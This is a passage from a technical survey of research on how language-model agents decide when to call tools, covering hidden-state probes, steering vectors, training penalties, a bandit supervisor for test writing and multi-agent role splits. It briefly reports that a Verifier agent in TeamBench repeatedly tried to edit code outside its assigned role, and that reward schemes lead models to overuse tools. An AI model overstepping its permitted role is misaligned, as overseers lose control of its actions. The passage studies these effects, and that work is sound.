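Each layer of a language model represents every token in the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of the prompt's last token, which exist before the model writes anything, contain information about the need for a tool.

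They first ran each model on 900 practice tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing the tool if the model failed. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each number in the hidden states a weight. If h is the list of numbers from all layers, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A high p predicts that the model will fail without the tool.

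The researchers measured the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen task that needs the tool gets a higher p than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. They worked almost as well on the two Llama models that had stopped calling tools when they had to reason.

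From this, Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. The evidence is weaker than the AUROC suggests, because hard tasks contain very large numbers, invented names and long programs, and a probe could learn to recognise these features without any information about the model's ability. These features may not fully explain the results, since the probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.91 when the researchers compared only medium tasks with one another, and they also worked on environments missing from their training data. But a probe trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones did nearly as well in one comparison, with 82.2% accuracy against 84.8% at about the same number of calls. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such surface cues.

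Their method for using the probe, Probe&Prefill, works in three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt, which it has to do anyway, and the harness copies the hidden states of the last token.
2. The probe computes p, and the harness compares it with a threshold. A higher threshold leads to fewer calls.
3. The harness writes the first sentence of the model's reply. If p is below the threshold, the sentence is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it is "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite.

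The probe adds less than a millisecond per task. With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, but the six models differed widely:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 88.3% | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 88.5% | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% | 92.4% | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% | 90.1% | −52% |
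| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 69.7% | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 88.3% | −34% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost almost ten points and Llama-3.3-70B gained five, so the small average loss doesn't predict the change for a particular model. The Llama models also tended to ignore the inserted sentence.

The method was better than the prompts at choosing which calls to cut. On hard tasks, the models made 0.24 fewer calls per task, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. The method also worked better than asking the model whether it needed tools. In one test, the harness asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task without tools and used the probability of "No" in place of p. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1% with this question and 90.4% with the probe.

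Results on search were mixed. Without retraining, the probe for Qwen3-4B scored 0.67 to 0.80 on six sets of questions for a search agent. With probes trained on each set, the method cut searches by about half on four of the sets and raised accuracy on those four by 0.8 to 9.5 points. On another set, it cut searches by 6% and lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 42.0%. These differences in accuracy are weak evidence, because each set had at most 250 test questions and the one with the largest gain had only 63.

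Wu and colleagues trained similar estimators of need and found that they allocated a limited number of tool calls better than the model did. When Gemma could search on at most 40% of the questions in the first task, it scored 0.71 if the estimator chose when to search and 0.67 if Gemma chose. Estimators of utility, which tried to predict whether the tool would improve the answer, were less reliable. An estimator of need only has to detect that the model will probably fail, but an estimator of utility also has to anticipate what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

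In mathematics, the estimator of need increased Mistral's calculator use from 5% to 43% of the problems, and Mistral's score fell from 51% to 43%. The estimator may have been right that Mistral would fail on many of these problems alone, but Mistral did even worse with the calculator.

### One verb can flip the decision

The wording of a request can also determine whether a model calls a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, using code-completion prompts where the only tool was `write_file`, which saves text to a file. One prompt began "Save the function body in solve.py" and then described the function. When the researchers changed only "Save" to "Explore", Qwen3-8B answered in text instead of calling the tool.

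They built 500 such pairs, with verbs like "write", "build" and "complete" on one side and "discuss", "review" and "inspect" on the other. The pairs isolated the decision for a study of the model's hidden states. Because they kept only pairs in which the verb flipped the decision, the experiment doesn't measure how often a single word has this effect. The flip also isn't necessarily a mistake, since a request to discuss a function is not a request to save a file.

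Qwen3-8B begins every tool call with a special marker, so its first token reveals the decision. Gong and colleagues took the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 24 of the model's 36 layers. They copied it from each "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt, and the model then called the tool in all 200 test pairs. Next, they averaged the difference between the two hidden states over 300 other pairs:

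μ = average of (h_write − h_discuss)

Adding μ to the hidden state made the model call the tool on every "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write" prompt.

The same μ worked outside these prompts, though less completely. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of the model's calls. Adding it produced a call in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. A random change of the same size affected at most 1.5% of turns of either kind. The researchers found comparable vectors in six other models, although some were much weaker.

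Their experiments also suggest that the model calls the tool by default, rather than because a verb such as "write" signals it to. The average probability of a call was 85% with neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process", but 0.4% with verbs such as "discuss", which activated components of the model that suppress the call. Switching off the five strongest of these components raised the call rate on the same "discuss" prompts to 25.5%.

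The default depended on the part of the prompt that explains how to write a tool call. Without that part, the probability of a call was close to zero for all verbs, which is partly expected because the explanation contains the marker counted as a call in the experiment. But when the explanation was the only part left, with no list of tools, the model almost always tried to call a tool, even when asked to discuss the code. Formatting instructions can therefore encourage a call even when no suitable tool exists.

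Adding μ leads to more tool calls and subtracting it leads to fewer. Gong and colleagues didn't measure whether the calls were useful, so their study doesn't show that either change improves an agent's decisions.

### Why models overuse tools

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models overuse tools because they misjudge what they can do without them and because their training rewards correct answers without penalizing tool calls.

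They first measured overuse. Each model answered a set of school mathematics problems eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for that model if at least four of the eight answers were correct. The model then tried again with optional access to a Python interpreter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the average number of calls per problem for four of the 16 models.

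| Model | Easy, no tool | Easy, with tool | Calls | Hard, no tool | Hard, with tool | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3 | 94.2 | 0.98 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 1.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 | 68.5 | 0.33 |

Gemini 3 Pro called the interpreter about as often on easy problems as on hard ones, which is good evidence that it wasn't using the tool according to need. The changes in accuracy are less reliable evidence. The researchers used the same eight answers to sort the problems and to score the model without tools, so problems on which it had been lucky were more likely to count as easy. On a second try, its score would tend to fall on the easy problems and rise on the hard ones even if nothing else changed. GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points on easy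 problems, but its calls can't easily explain the loss. It made only one call for every ten easy problems, so nearly half of those calls would have had to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

To test the first explanation, Zeng and colleagues collected 1,024 unaided answers to each problem and used the share of correct ones to measure what the model could do alone. They found no consistent relationship between this share and the number of tool calls, whereas a model that judged its own ability well would call the tool less as the share rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, and often made none on problems it solved unaided less than 20% of the time.

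Zeng and colleagues describe this as an illusion about the model's own knowledge, while Sun and colleagues argue that the model has the information but doesn't use it. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a model's hidden states could help predict whether it will fail even if the model makes little use of them when choosing an action or answering a question about itself. Call counts alone can't distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that doesn't use it.

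The second explanation comes from a condition much like the one in the cost model. A call is justified only if

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R)(C_tool − C_no tool)

where R is the reward for a correct answer, the Cs are the costs of the two options, and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. Reinforcement learning for tool use usually rewards only the final answer, which makes λ zero. The right side then disappears, and even a gain of one hundredth of a percentage point justifies a call.

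In one training run on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. Some of this increase was probably useful, since the model also solved far more competition problems by the end. But many of the extra calls evidently achieved little, because when the researchers added a small penalty for each call, the number of calls fell by about two thirds and accuracy fell by about one point on average.

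The lack of a penalty for tool calls can explain why a model uses a tool for a tiny benefit, but not why it makes calls that lower its accuracy, because even a reward based only on outcomes discourages those. A model might make them because it underestimates its own answers or trusts the tool too much. The default that Gong and colleagues found is another possible explanation. It could also contribute to a different kind of overuse. When Zeng and colleagues offered models only tools that were irrelevant to the question, the leading models still called one about 20% of the time.

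### From calculators to linters and tests

None of these experiments gave a model a linter, a type checker or a project's test suite. Zeng and colleagues used only Python interpreters for mathematics, and the tasks in When2Tool's code environment are to give the output of a short program. In both cases the tool can supply the answer itself, whereas a test provides evidence about code the agent has already written, which the agent still has to repair if the test fails. Estimating the need for a test suite would require predicting whether the agent's latest patch is wrong, and estimating its utility would also require predicting whether the agent could fix the patch.

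Another difference is that most of the models here decided whether to call a tool only once, at the start of a short task, while a coding agent can run a check after any edit, and its need for one changes as it writes code. A probe that reads the prompt before the model generates its first token can't detect a bug that the agent hasn't written yet, although a harness could run the probe again later.

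The evidence suggests that coding agents both skip tools they need and call tools that help little. Claude Opus 4.6 skipped a mandatory type checker, while two commercial agents ran tests that barely raised their resolve rate on SWE-bench. In a rough version of the hindsight comparison, test runs made the difference between failure and success in at most 21 of the SWE-bench experiment's 400 pairs of attempts, or about 5%. By comparison, search improved GPT-5.5's answers on 39% of the questions in Wu and colleagues' first task, so a controller tuned on search questions could badly overestimate how often a coding agent needs to run its tests.

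## Can the decision to call a tool be improved?

Probe&Prefill improved the decision for some models by reading their hidden states. Other researchers have given the model explicit probabilities, penalized it for tool calls during training, or had a separate program make the decision. Each approach brought some gain, but mostly on tasks much smaller than repairing a bug in a large project.

### Guess now or check first

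*Calibrate-Then-Act* starts with a version of the Pandora's box problem. Exactly one of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the agent knows how likely each box is to hold it. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or verify one, which reveals whether the prize is inside. Each verification multiplies the final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. For a coding agent, verifying resembles writing a unit test for a suspected bug, and committing resembles fixing it straight away.

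The agent only needs to consider the likeliest box. Let q be the probability that this box holds the prize, and V′ the value of playing on with the other boxes if it turns out to be empty. Then

value of committing = q

value of verifying = γ[q + (1 − q)V′]

and the agent should choose the larger. When only one box is left, its value is 1, because the prize must be there.

Suppose a bug is in one of three functions, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and γ is 0.8. If a check clears the first function, the other two have probabilities of 75% and 25%. Committing at that point is worth 0.75, while verifying is worth 0.8 because either result identifies the faulty function, so V′ is 0.8. At the start, committing is worth 0.6 and verifying is worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.736, so the agent should check before it repairs anything.

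If each check reduces the reward more, so that γ is 0.65, V′ becomes 0.75 and verifying is worth only 0.585. Committing is worth 0.6, so the agent should repair the first function immediately. The paper also gives a shorter rule: commit if the probability is greater than γ. That rule is exact only when two boxes are left. Here it would lead the agent to verify, because 60% is less than 65%, even though committing is better.

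Qwen3-8B played 100 games with three boxes. When it had the probabilities, it followed the optimal strategy in 94% of games if it could reason before acting, but in only 20% if it couldn't. In one game without reasoning, γ was 0.2 and one box had a 68% chance of holding the prize. The model first verified a box with a 4% chance, although guessing the 68% box at once was worth more than three times as much as verifying any box. Without the probabilities, it matched the optimal strategy in 23% of games, but this is weak evidence about its judgement because the optimal strategy depends on those probabilities.

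### A file in an unknown format

The file-reading task is closer to programming. The agent has to answer a question about a data file, such as which user has the highest score, without knowing the file's format. Commas, semicolons or tabs may separate the columns, the quotation marks may be single or double, and there may be an extra row at the top. The agent can probe any of these three settings and learn its true value, or it can run code that assumes a format. The reward for a correct answer is

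R = d_uᵁ × d_cᶜ

where U is the number of probes, C is the number of code runs, and d_u and d_c are their discounts. A wrong answer earns nothing.

The file's name can hint at its settings. For a file called `must_eu.csv`, the most likely values of the three settings had probabilities of about 85%, 59% and 61%, so code that assumed all three would read the file correctly about 30% of the time. With d_u at 0.77 and d_c at 0.35, probing all three settings and then running correct code would earn 0.16. Running the code first would earn an average of 0.11 from the first attempt, plus whatever the agent could still earn after a failed run.

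An agent could learn these hints during training, but ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach it to act on them. The researchers trained a separate, tiny model to predict the format from the name, and put its probabilities in the agent's prompt. The agent then only has to make the decision. The table shows averages over 300 test files, each tested with four different penalties for running code.

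| Agent | Probes | Code runs | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompt with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

The agent trained with probabilities adapted to the penalty for each action, while the agent trained without them always began with a probe, even when running code carried a smaller penalty. The next table shows how much more reward the agent trained with probabilities earned than three alternatives. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

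| Cost of a code run, in probes | Compared with always testing first | Compared with always coding first | Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.085* | +0.015 | +0.022* |
| 1 | +0.051* | +0.006 | +0.012* |
| 2 | +0.017* | +0.015 | +0.003 |
| 4 | −0.002 | +0.029* | −0.001 |

The adaptive agent was never significantly worse than either fixed policy, but at every cost ratio one of them did about as well. A developer who knows that a code run costs about as much as a probe could tell the agent to run its code first. Adapting is more useful when costs vary from task to task.

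The probabilities also have to be fairly accurate. The tiny model predicted 67% of the settings correctly, about the best possible in this task. When the researchers corrupted its predictions so that only 52% were correct, the average reward fell to 0.251, lower than ordinary reinforcement learning achieved without probabilities. Confidently wrong predictions lowered the reward to 0.203.

The model's own probabilities may be inaccurate. In a second experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was that it could answer factual questions without a search. On a scale from 0 to 1, its stated confidence was off by an average of 0.618. A correction fitted to questions with known answers reduced the error to 0.029. With the corrected figures in the prompt, the reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. *CalVerT* (2026) also reports a better balance of accuracy and cost when question-answering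 agents receive corrected confidence estimates after each turn.

### Charging for calls during training

Another approach changes the reward that the model learns from. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for each tool call:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × number of calls

*OTC* (2025) was an early method that rewarded models for answering correctly with few calls. Penalizing calls is risky at the start of training, when the model may not yet use the tool well. Suppose it answers 30% of questions correctly with one call and 25% without, and each call subtracts a penalty λ of 0.1 from the reward. The average reward is 0.20 with the tool and 0.25 without, so training teaches the model to avoid the tool. Practice with the tool might have raised its accuracy to 60%, but the model can't get that practice once it stops making calls.

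*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse. Partway through training with a conventional efficiency reward, a 27-billion-parameter model drifted towards making no calls. The paper also points out that the training method can make the problem worse. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty for each call no longer distinguishes them.

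A model may learn well and still end up making few tool calls. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), agents for visual tasks almost stopped using tools during ordinary reinforcement learning, while their accuracy rose. Agents that never had tools ended up less accurate, so early practice with tools seems to have helped.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, try to avoid the collapse by charging mainly for calls on questions that the model can already answer. Their method, EAPO, has the model attempt each training question 16 times, with tools switched off in at least two of the attempts. These show whether the model can manage alone. EAPO then computes

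d = 1 − share of attempts that are correct

ε = exp(−β(c − c_min))

adjusted reward = [d + (1 − d)ε] × R

where R is the ordinary reward, c is the number of calls in the attempt, c_min is the smallest number in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the charge. The main experiments used β = 1. Attempts without tools always have ε = 1, so they pay nothing.

For example, suppose an attempt uses two calls and is correct, but the model also answered the question correctly without tools. If 12 of the 16 attempts were correct, d is 0.25 and the attempt keeps only 35% of its reward. If only 2 were correct, d is 0.875 and it keeps 89%. The penalty is therefore small early in training, when most attempts fail. Consistent with this, changing β made little difference in roughly the first 25 training steps. Chen and colleagues didn't test directly whether a fixed penalty would have made their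 models avoid tools.

They compared EAPO with GRPO on five sets of math problems, where the model could use Python, and four sets of factual questions, where it could search. The table shows average scores and tool calls per question, with GRPO's figure first.

| Model | Mathematics score | Calls | Factual score | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7 → 55.0 | 1.13 → 0.97 | 36.3 → 42.9 | 2.54 → 2.01 |
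| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 → 63.5 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 46.8 → 51.6 | 2.87 → 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3 → 55.1 | 1.11 → 0.99 | 48.7 → 52.2 | 3.04 → 2.11 |

Across all nine sets, models trained with EAPO made 18% to 25% fewer calls and scored 7% to 10% higher in relative terms, or four to five points. Most of the avoided calls were searches. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90.2% without tools before any of this training. After EAPO, it solved 92.0% but still called Python about once per problem, so it evidently had not learned to do easy arithmetic without the tool.

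EAPO also gives extra weight to words that the model was unsure of in correct answers, so the penalty on tool calls doesn't explain all of the improvement in scores. On one factual set, removing the adjusted reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's searches per question from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered its score from 54.1 to 51.2. On one mathematics set, the number of calls hardly changed.

*AdaTIR* (2026) also supports adjusting the penalty for tool calls to the difficulty of the problem. In its comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, OTC reduced accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. AdaTIR's method made 44.4% fewer calls on a set of 30 competition problems and raised accuracy by 6.6 points, or only about two problems.

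Other methods decide in advance how many calls a task should take. Ye and colleagues had a judge model reduce a successful trajectory to its essential steps, and used the number of steps as the task's budget. This budget stays fixed, whereas c_min in EAPO can fall as the model makes fewer calls, which tightens the standard. They also added a successful trajectory with tool calls to every group, so that even a group of failed attempts without tools would include a success for comparison. None of their three models stopped making calls, although the 9-billion-parameter model became less accurate on one group of benchmarks. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) sets the budget above the number of calls in the reference solution, allowing six calls when the solution takes four. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalizes only calls that a judge model considers unnecessary.

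### A supervisor for a test-writing agent

In *SCATE*, Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) leave the model unchanged and train a small program to supervise it. The agent writes tests for a Java class, and the supervisor decides after each round what should happen next. Agents tend to stop too early, after testing only the easy parts of the code, and the supervisor is meant to prevent this.

The supervisor is a contextual bandit, a learning method that observes a situation, chooses one of a few actions, and receives a reward for that action only. Over time, it learns which action gives the highest reward in each situation. It is simpler than full reinforcement learning because it optimizes only the immediate reward.

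SCATE's bandit has three actions:

- **Default** asks the agent for more tests with a standard prompt.
- **Analysis** uses the same prompt and adds a static analysis tool. The tool lists up to ten poorly tested methods, a path through each that the tests have missed, and the outside code that each method calls.
- **Stop** ends the work on this class.

The bandit sees six numbers: the size of the class, two measures of its complexity, the share of lines and branches that the tests reach, and the amount of untested logic left. (A branch is one outcome of a decision in the code, such as an `if`.) For each action a, it computes

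score = x · θₐ + α × uₐ(x)

where x contains the six numbers and a constant, θₐ contains the learned weights, and uₐ(x) is larger when the bandit has little experience of that action in similar situations. The factor α controls how much it experiments. It takes the action with the highest score. Stop always scores 0, so the bandit stops when both other scores are negative.

The reward for a round of test writing is

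- g × m − cost, if coverage rises
- −cost − 0.5, if it doesn't

Here g is the share of the remaining coverage gap that the new tests closed, averaged over lines and branches. The multiplier m = 1 + ln(1 + k) grows with k, the amount of newly tested logic, and the cost is in dollars. Suppose a round raises line coverage from 80% to 90% and branch coverage from 60% to 70%, with k = 10 and a cost of $0.08. Then g is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, m is about 3.4, and the reward is about 1.19. If the round had achieved nothing, the reward would have been −0.58. At these prices, the fixed penalty of 0.5 pushes the bandit to stop far more than the cost does.

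Gu and colleagues took 120 complex classes from 14 open-source projects, trained the bandit on 40 and tested it on the other 80. The agent was Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and SCATE allowed up to ten rounds per class. In the table, the mutation score is the share of planted errors that the tests caught.

| Method | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Cost per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
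| Default, one round | 50.5% | 43.8% | – | $0.079 |
| Analysis, one round | 49.6% | 43.9% | – | $0.085 |
| Default, eight rounds | 77.3% | 70.2% | 59.6% | $0.797 |
| Analysis, eight rounds | 74.7% | 67.5% | 58.1% | $0.567 |
| SCATE, 7.9 rounds on average | 82.8% | 74.7% | 64.7% | $0.693 |

The paper's headline gain of 32.3 points in line coverage compares SCATE with a single round. Compared with eight Default rounds, which is fairer, SCATE gained 5.5 points in line coverage and 4.5 in branch coverage, both statistically significant, at 13% lower cost. Training the bandit cost $48.40, which the saving of about ten cents per class would recover after about 465 classes.

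The bandit always began with Default, which raised coverage by an average of 43.8 points in the first round. It used Analysis on about a third of the classes, mostly larger and more complex ones. By the tenth round, it had stopped early on 40% of classes. These choices seem sensible, since the static analysis tool made no difference in a single round. However, no condition mixed the two actions at random or switched to Analysis after a fixed number of rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the bandit's choices.

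With Claude Code and Claude Haiku 4.5, one round already covered 84.3% of lines for $0.518. SCATE raised coverage to 90.3% for $1.143, in an average of 2.1 rounds.

Coverage is an imperfect goal. SCATE discards a round's tests if any of them fail, which keeps out broken tests but can discard a test that failed because it found a real bug. Its tests are better at detecting future changes than at finding existing mistakes.

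### What each approach needs

| | *Calibrate-Then-Act* | EAPO | SCATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past cases from which to estimate probabilities | 10,000 worked examples, then practice questions | 40 classes |
| Access to the model's weights | Only for the version with reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Known cost for each call | Yes, stated in the prompt | No, every call counts the same | Yes, read from the agent's logs after each round |
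| Signal of success | Correct answers to past tasks | Correct answers during training | Coverage after every round |
| Tasks | Small data files and factual questions | Mathematics and factual questions | Single classes in real Java projects |

A team that uses a commercial model through an API can't retrain it with EAPO or use Probe&Prefill, which needs access to hidden states. Such a team could use SCATE or put probabilities in the prompt. Stating a budget in the prompt is easier, but the small agent that Lin and colleagues tested didn't stay within one.

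A signal of success is the hardest requirement to meet in bug repair. SCATE can keep learning while in use because it can measure coverage after every round, but a bug-fixing agent has no comparable measure of whether its patch is correct. The signal is easier to get during training because benchmarks come with official tests, which Tao and colleagues used to reward ExecCritic's agents. A coding agent's probabilities would also have to allow for errors in its tests, whereas a probe in the file-reading task is never wrong.

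None of the three has been tried on repairing bugs across a whole repository. The closest experiment at that scale is *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action that a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model picks the best before anything runs. This check evaluates the agent's next step and is not a linter or a test, but the decision about when to use it is similar.

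On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this raised the resolve rate of MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.5% to 77.2% and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.6% to 74.3%. It checked fewer than 4% of steps and added 9% to the cost for MiniMax and 13% for DeepSeek, not counting the small model's own computation. Each gain is eight or nine tasks, and MiniMax's results varied by nearly as much between runs, so chance could explain part of the gains. Having MiniMax compare alternatives at every step more than tripled the cost and didn't help.

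Comparing alternatives only at the closing steps of a task may capture most of the benefit. In a preliminary test by Zou and colleagues, MiniMax did this and resolved 76.6% of tasks while checking 4% of steps, at 1.29 times the normal cost. Much of the extra cost came from using the large model as its own judge, which a smaller judge would avoid.

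## How should several agents share the tools?

When several agents work on the same code, the harness has to determine when a tool runs, which agent may run it, which agents read the result, and which may change the code in response. Most systems use one of three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees the raw output | Who may act on it | What a summary can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has all the tools | The agent that ran the tool | The same agent | The fact that the check ran, and on which version of the code |
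| Each role has its own tools | The tool's owner | Usually another agent, which edits the code | Details that the owner thought unimportant |
| One agent decides, others execute | The agent that carried out the step | The deciding agent, by giving a new instruction | Requirements on the way down, and details of the result on the way back |

In the `stats.py` example, suppose a testing agent finds that `average([])` raises a `ZeroDivisionError` on line 2, but reports only that one of two tests fails. The coding agent then has to run the tests again to find the error, or guess what it is if it has no test runner.

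Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base an argument for single agents on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the fact that an agent needs, X the tool's output, and M a message written from X alone. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a test log can't reveal more about the bug than the log does. But the theorem assumes a reader that makes full use of what it receives, and language models often don't. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of its context. A two-line summary of a very long log could help for that reason.

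Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, measured how much gets lost between agents. Their benchmark runs each role in a separate container with its own permissions:

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read the code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the code and run commands | No | Yes | No |
| Read the Executor's logs | No | Yes | Yes |
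| Give the final verdict | No | No | Yes |

In 792 runs on 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained an average of 79% of the critical terms in the requirements. Only 21% of the terms that the Planner passed on appeared in the Executor's tool calls and their output. The true loss is smaller, since an Executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words.

Few coding agents divide their tools this strictly. Of the agents whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines, only Prometheus offers different sets of tools at different decision points. AutoCodeRover's search agent has eight tools, none of which can edit a file or run a command. mini-SWE-agent has only a shell, so it is hard to restrict a role unless the sandbox blocks particular commands.

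Instructions alone don't keep agents in their roles. TeamBench compared enforced permissions with a version where every role had the same tools and only the prompt assigned the work. Pass rates did not differ significantly, but the Verifier tried to edit the code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with enforced permissions.

### RA-Gen: one agent uses the tools

*RA-Gen* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing secure code in which only one of four agents, the Searcher, runs a ReAct loop. The Planner divides the task, the Searcher reasons and calls external tools, CodeGen writes the code, and the Extractor pulls the code out of the answer and validates it.

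One published example asks for a safe way to copy a string into a buffer in C. A buffer is a block of memory of fixed size, and a string that is too long for it can overwrite whatever lies beyond. The task moves through the system as follows:

1. The Planner identifies the problem as one of string handling and buffer safety, and turns it into subtasks.
2. The Searcher works out what it needs to know, searches online for secure string operations, and reads the results. It can alternate between reasoning and searching.
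3. CodeGen writes an implementation from the subtask and the Searcher's reasoning.
4. The Extractor validates the code. If validation fails, the Planner receives feedback and adjusts the subtask.
5. CodeGen combines the validated pieces, and the Extractor validates the whole program. If that fails, the process starts again from the Planner.

Only the Searcher sees the search results. The paper defines CodeGen's work as

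C = CodeGen(S, R)

where S is the set of subtasks and R the Searcher's reasoning. If the Searcher reads a warning and leaves it out of its reasoning, the agent that writes the code never receives it.

Liu and colleagues list security scanners among the Searcher's tools, but the Searcher acts before CodeGen has written any code. A scanner could therefore check the new code only if the subtask failed validation and ran again. The paper doesn't name a tool for the Extractor's validation.

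Liu and colleagues tested RA-Gen on SVEN, a dataset for secure code generation. They used CodeQL, a static analyser that searches code for known patterns of weakness, to check whether each program was secure. A program passed if it compiled and ran without errors.

| System | Secure | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5% | 97.6% |
| RA-Gen with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4 | 92.3% | 94.2% |
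| CodeQwen1.5 | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.2% | 92.2% |

The 19.3-point gain over GPT-3.5 Turbo alone is large, but it is weak evidence that dividing the work into four roles helps. No condition removed an agent or gave a single GPT-3.5 Turbo agent the same search engine and number of attempts. Either the search results or the retries alone could account for much of the improvement.

The lead over GPT-4 is only 2.5 points. The paper lists just 22 scenarios, covering eight kinds of weakness, with tasks such as deleting an email subscription from a database. If the security rate is an average over these scenarios, each one counts for about 4.5 points, more than the entire lead. GPT-4 also reached 92.3% without any tools, and 2026 models are far stronger, so such a system may have little left to gain on this benchmark.

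CodeQL alone is a weak measure of the result. The pass rate doesn't make up for this, because a program that runs without errors can still return the wrong answer. When Lunghi and colleagues scored guided code with an independent oracle, most of the apparent gains disappeared. RA-Gen's gains might hold up better, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### AutoSafeCoder: separate agents for analysis and fuzzing

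An earlier system, *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024), gave each kind of check to its own agent. Its three agents were built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. A Coding Agent writes Python code. A Static Analyzer Agent reviews it and sends back the category of each weakness with a suggested remedy, for up to four rounds. A Fuzzing Agent then runs the code on many varied inputs to try to make it crash.

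The Static Analyzer Agent is a language model prompted to look for weaknesses from a standard catalogue. Despite its name, it doesn't run a static analyser. The Coding Agent therefore receives another model's opinion, which may be wrong in ways that an alert from a fixed rule would not be.

The Fuzzing Agent does run the code. The model proposes sensible starting inputs, and a program alters them 150 times according to their type, for example by changing a number or shuffling the characters of a string. If an input causes a crash, the Coding Agent receives the actual input and error so it can fix the code, and the harness then reruns the revised code on that input.

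Nunez and colleagues tested AutoSafeCoder on 121 security tasks and scanned the resulting programs with Bandit. Bandit flagged 59 programs (49%) from GPT-4o alone and 44 (36%) from AutoSafeCoder. Twenty-five of those 44 had the same type of weakness, which four rounds of review had evidently failed to remove.

Fuzzing contributed little. Only 65 programs went through it, partly because many of the others had incompatible dependencies or needed privileges that the sandbox didn't allow. Five crashed, and the Coding Agent fixed all five. On HumanEval, AutoSafeCoder solved 87.8% of the problems and GPT-4o alone solved 90.9%, a difference of five problems out of 164.

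As with RA-Gen, the team gets several attempts in this comparison and the single model gets only one. A fairer test would let GPT-4o criticise its own code for four rounds. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, Self-Refine, which works this way, did almost as well as analyser-guided revision when both used the newer DeepSeek model.

### ReCodeAgent: shared tools and separate jobs

The translation system in *ReCodeAgent* combines shared tools with a fixed division of labour among four agents, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They share the language-server tools and two project-analysis tools, which list a project's directories and the classes and functions in a file. The agents work in this order:

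1. The Analyzer studies the project, looks for equivalent libraries in the new language, and writes a design.
2. The Planning agent lists everything that needs translating, maps old names to new ones, creates files with empty functions, and writes a plan that puts dependencies first.
3. The Translator fills in the functions and translates the project's tests.
4. The Validator runs the tests, looks for functions that no test reaches, and writes more tests for them. It sends the Translator a report with the failing tests and error traces.

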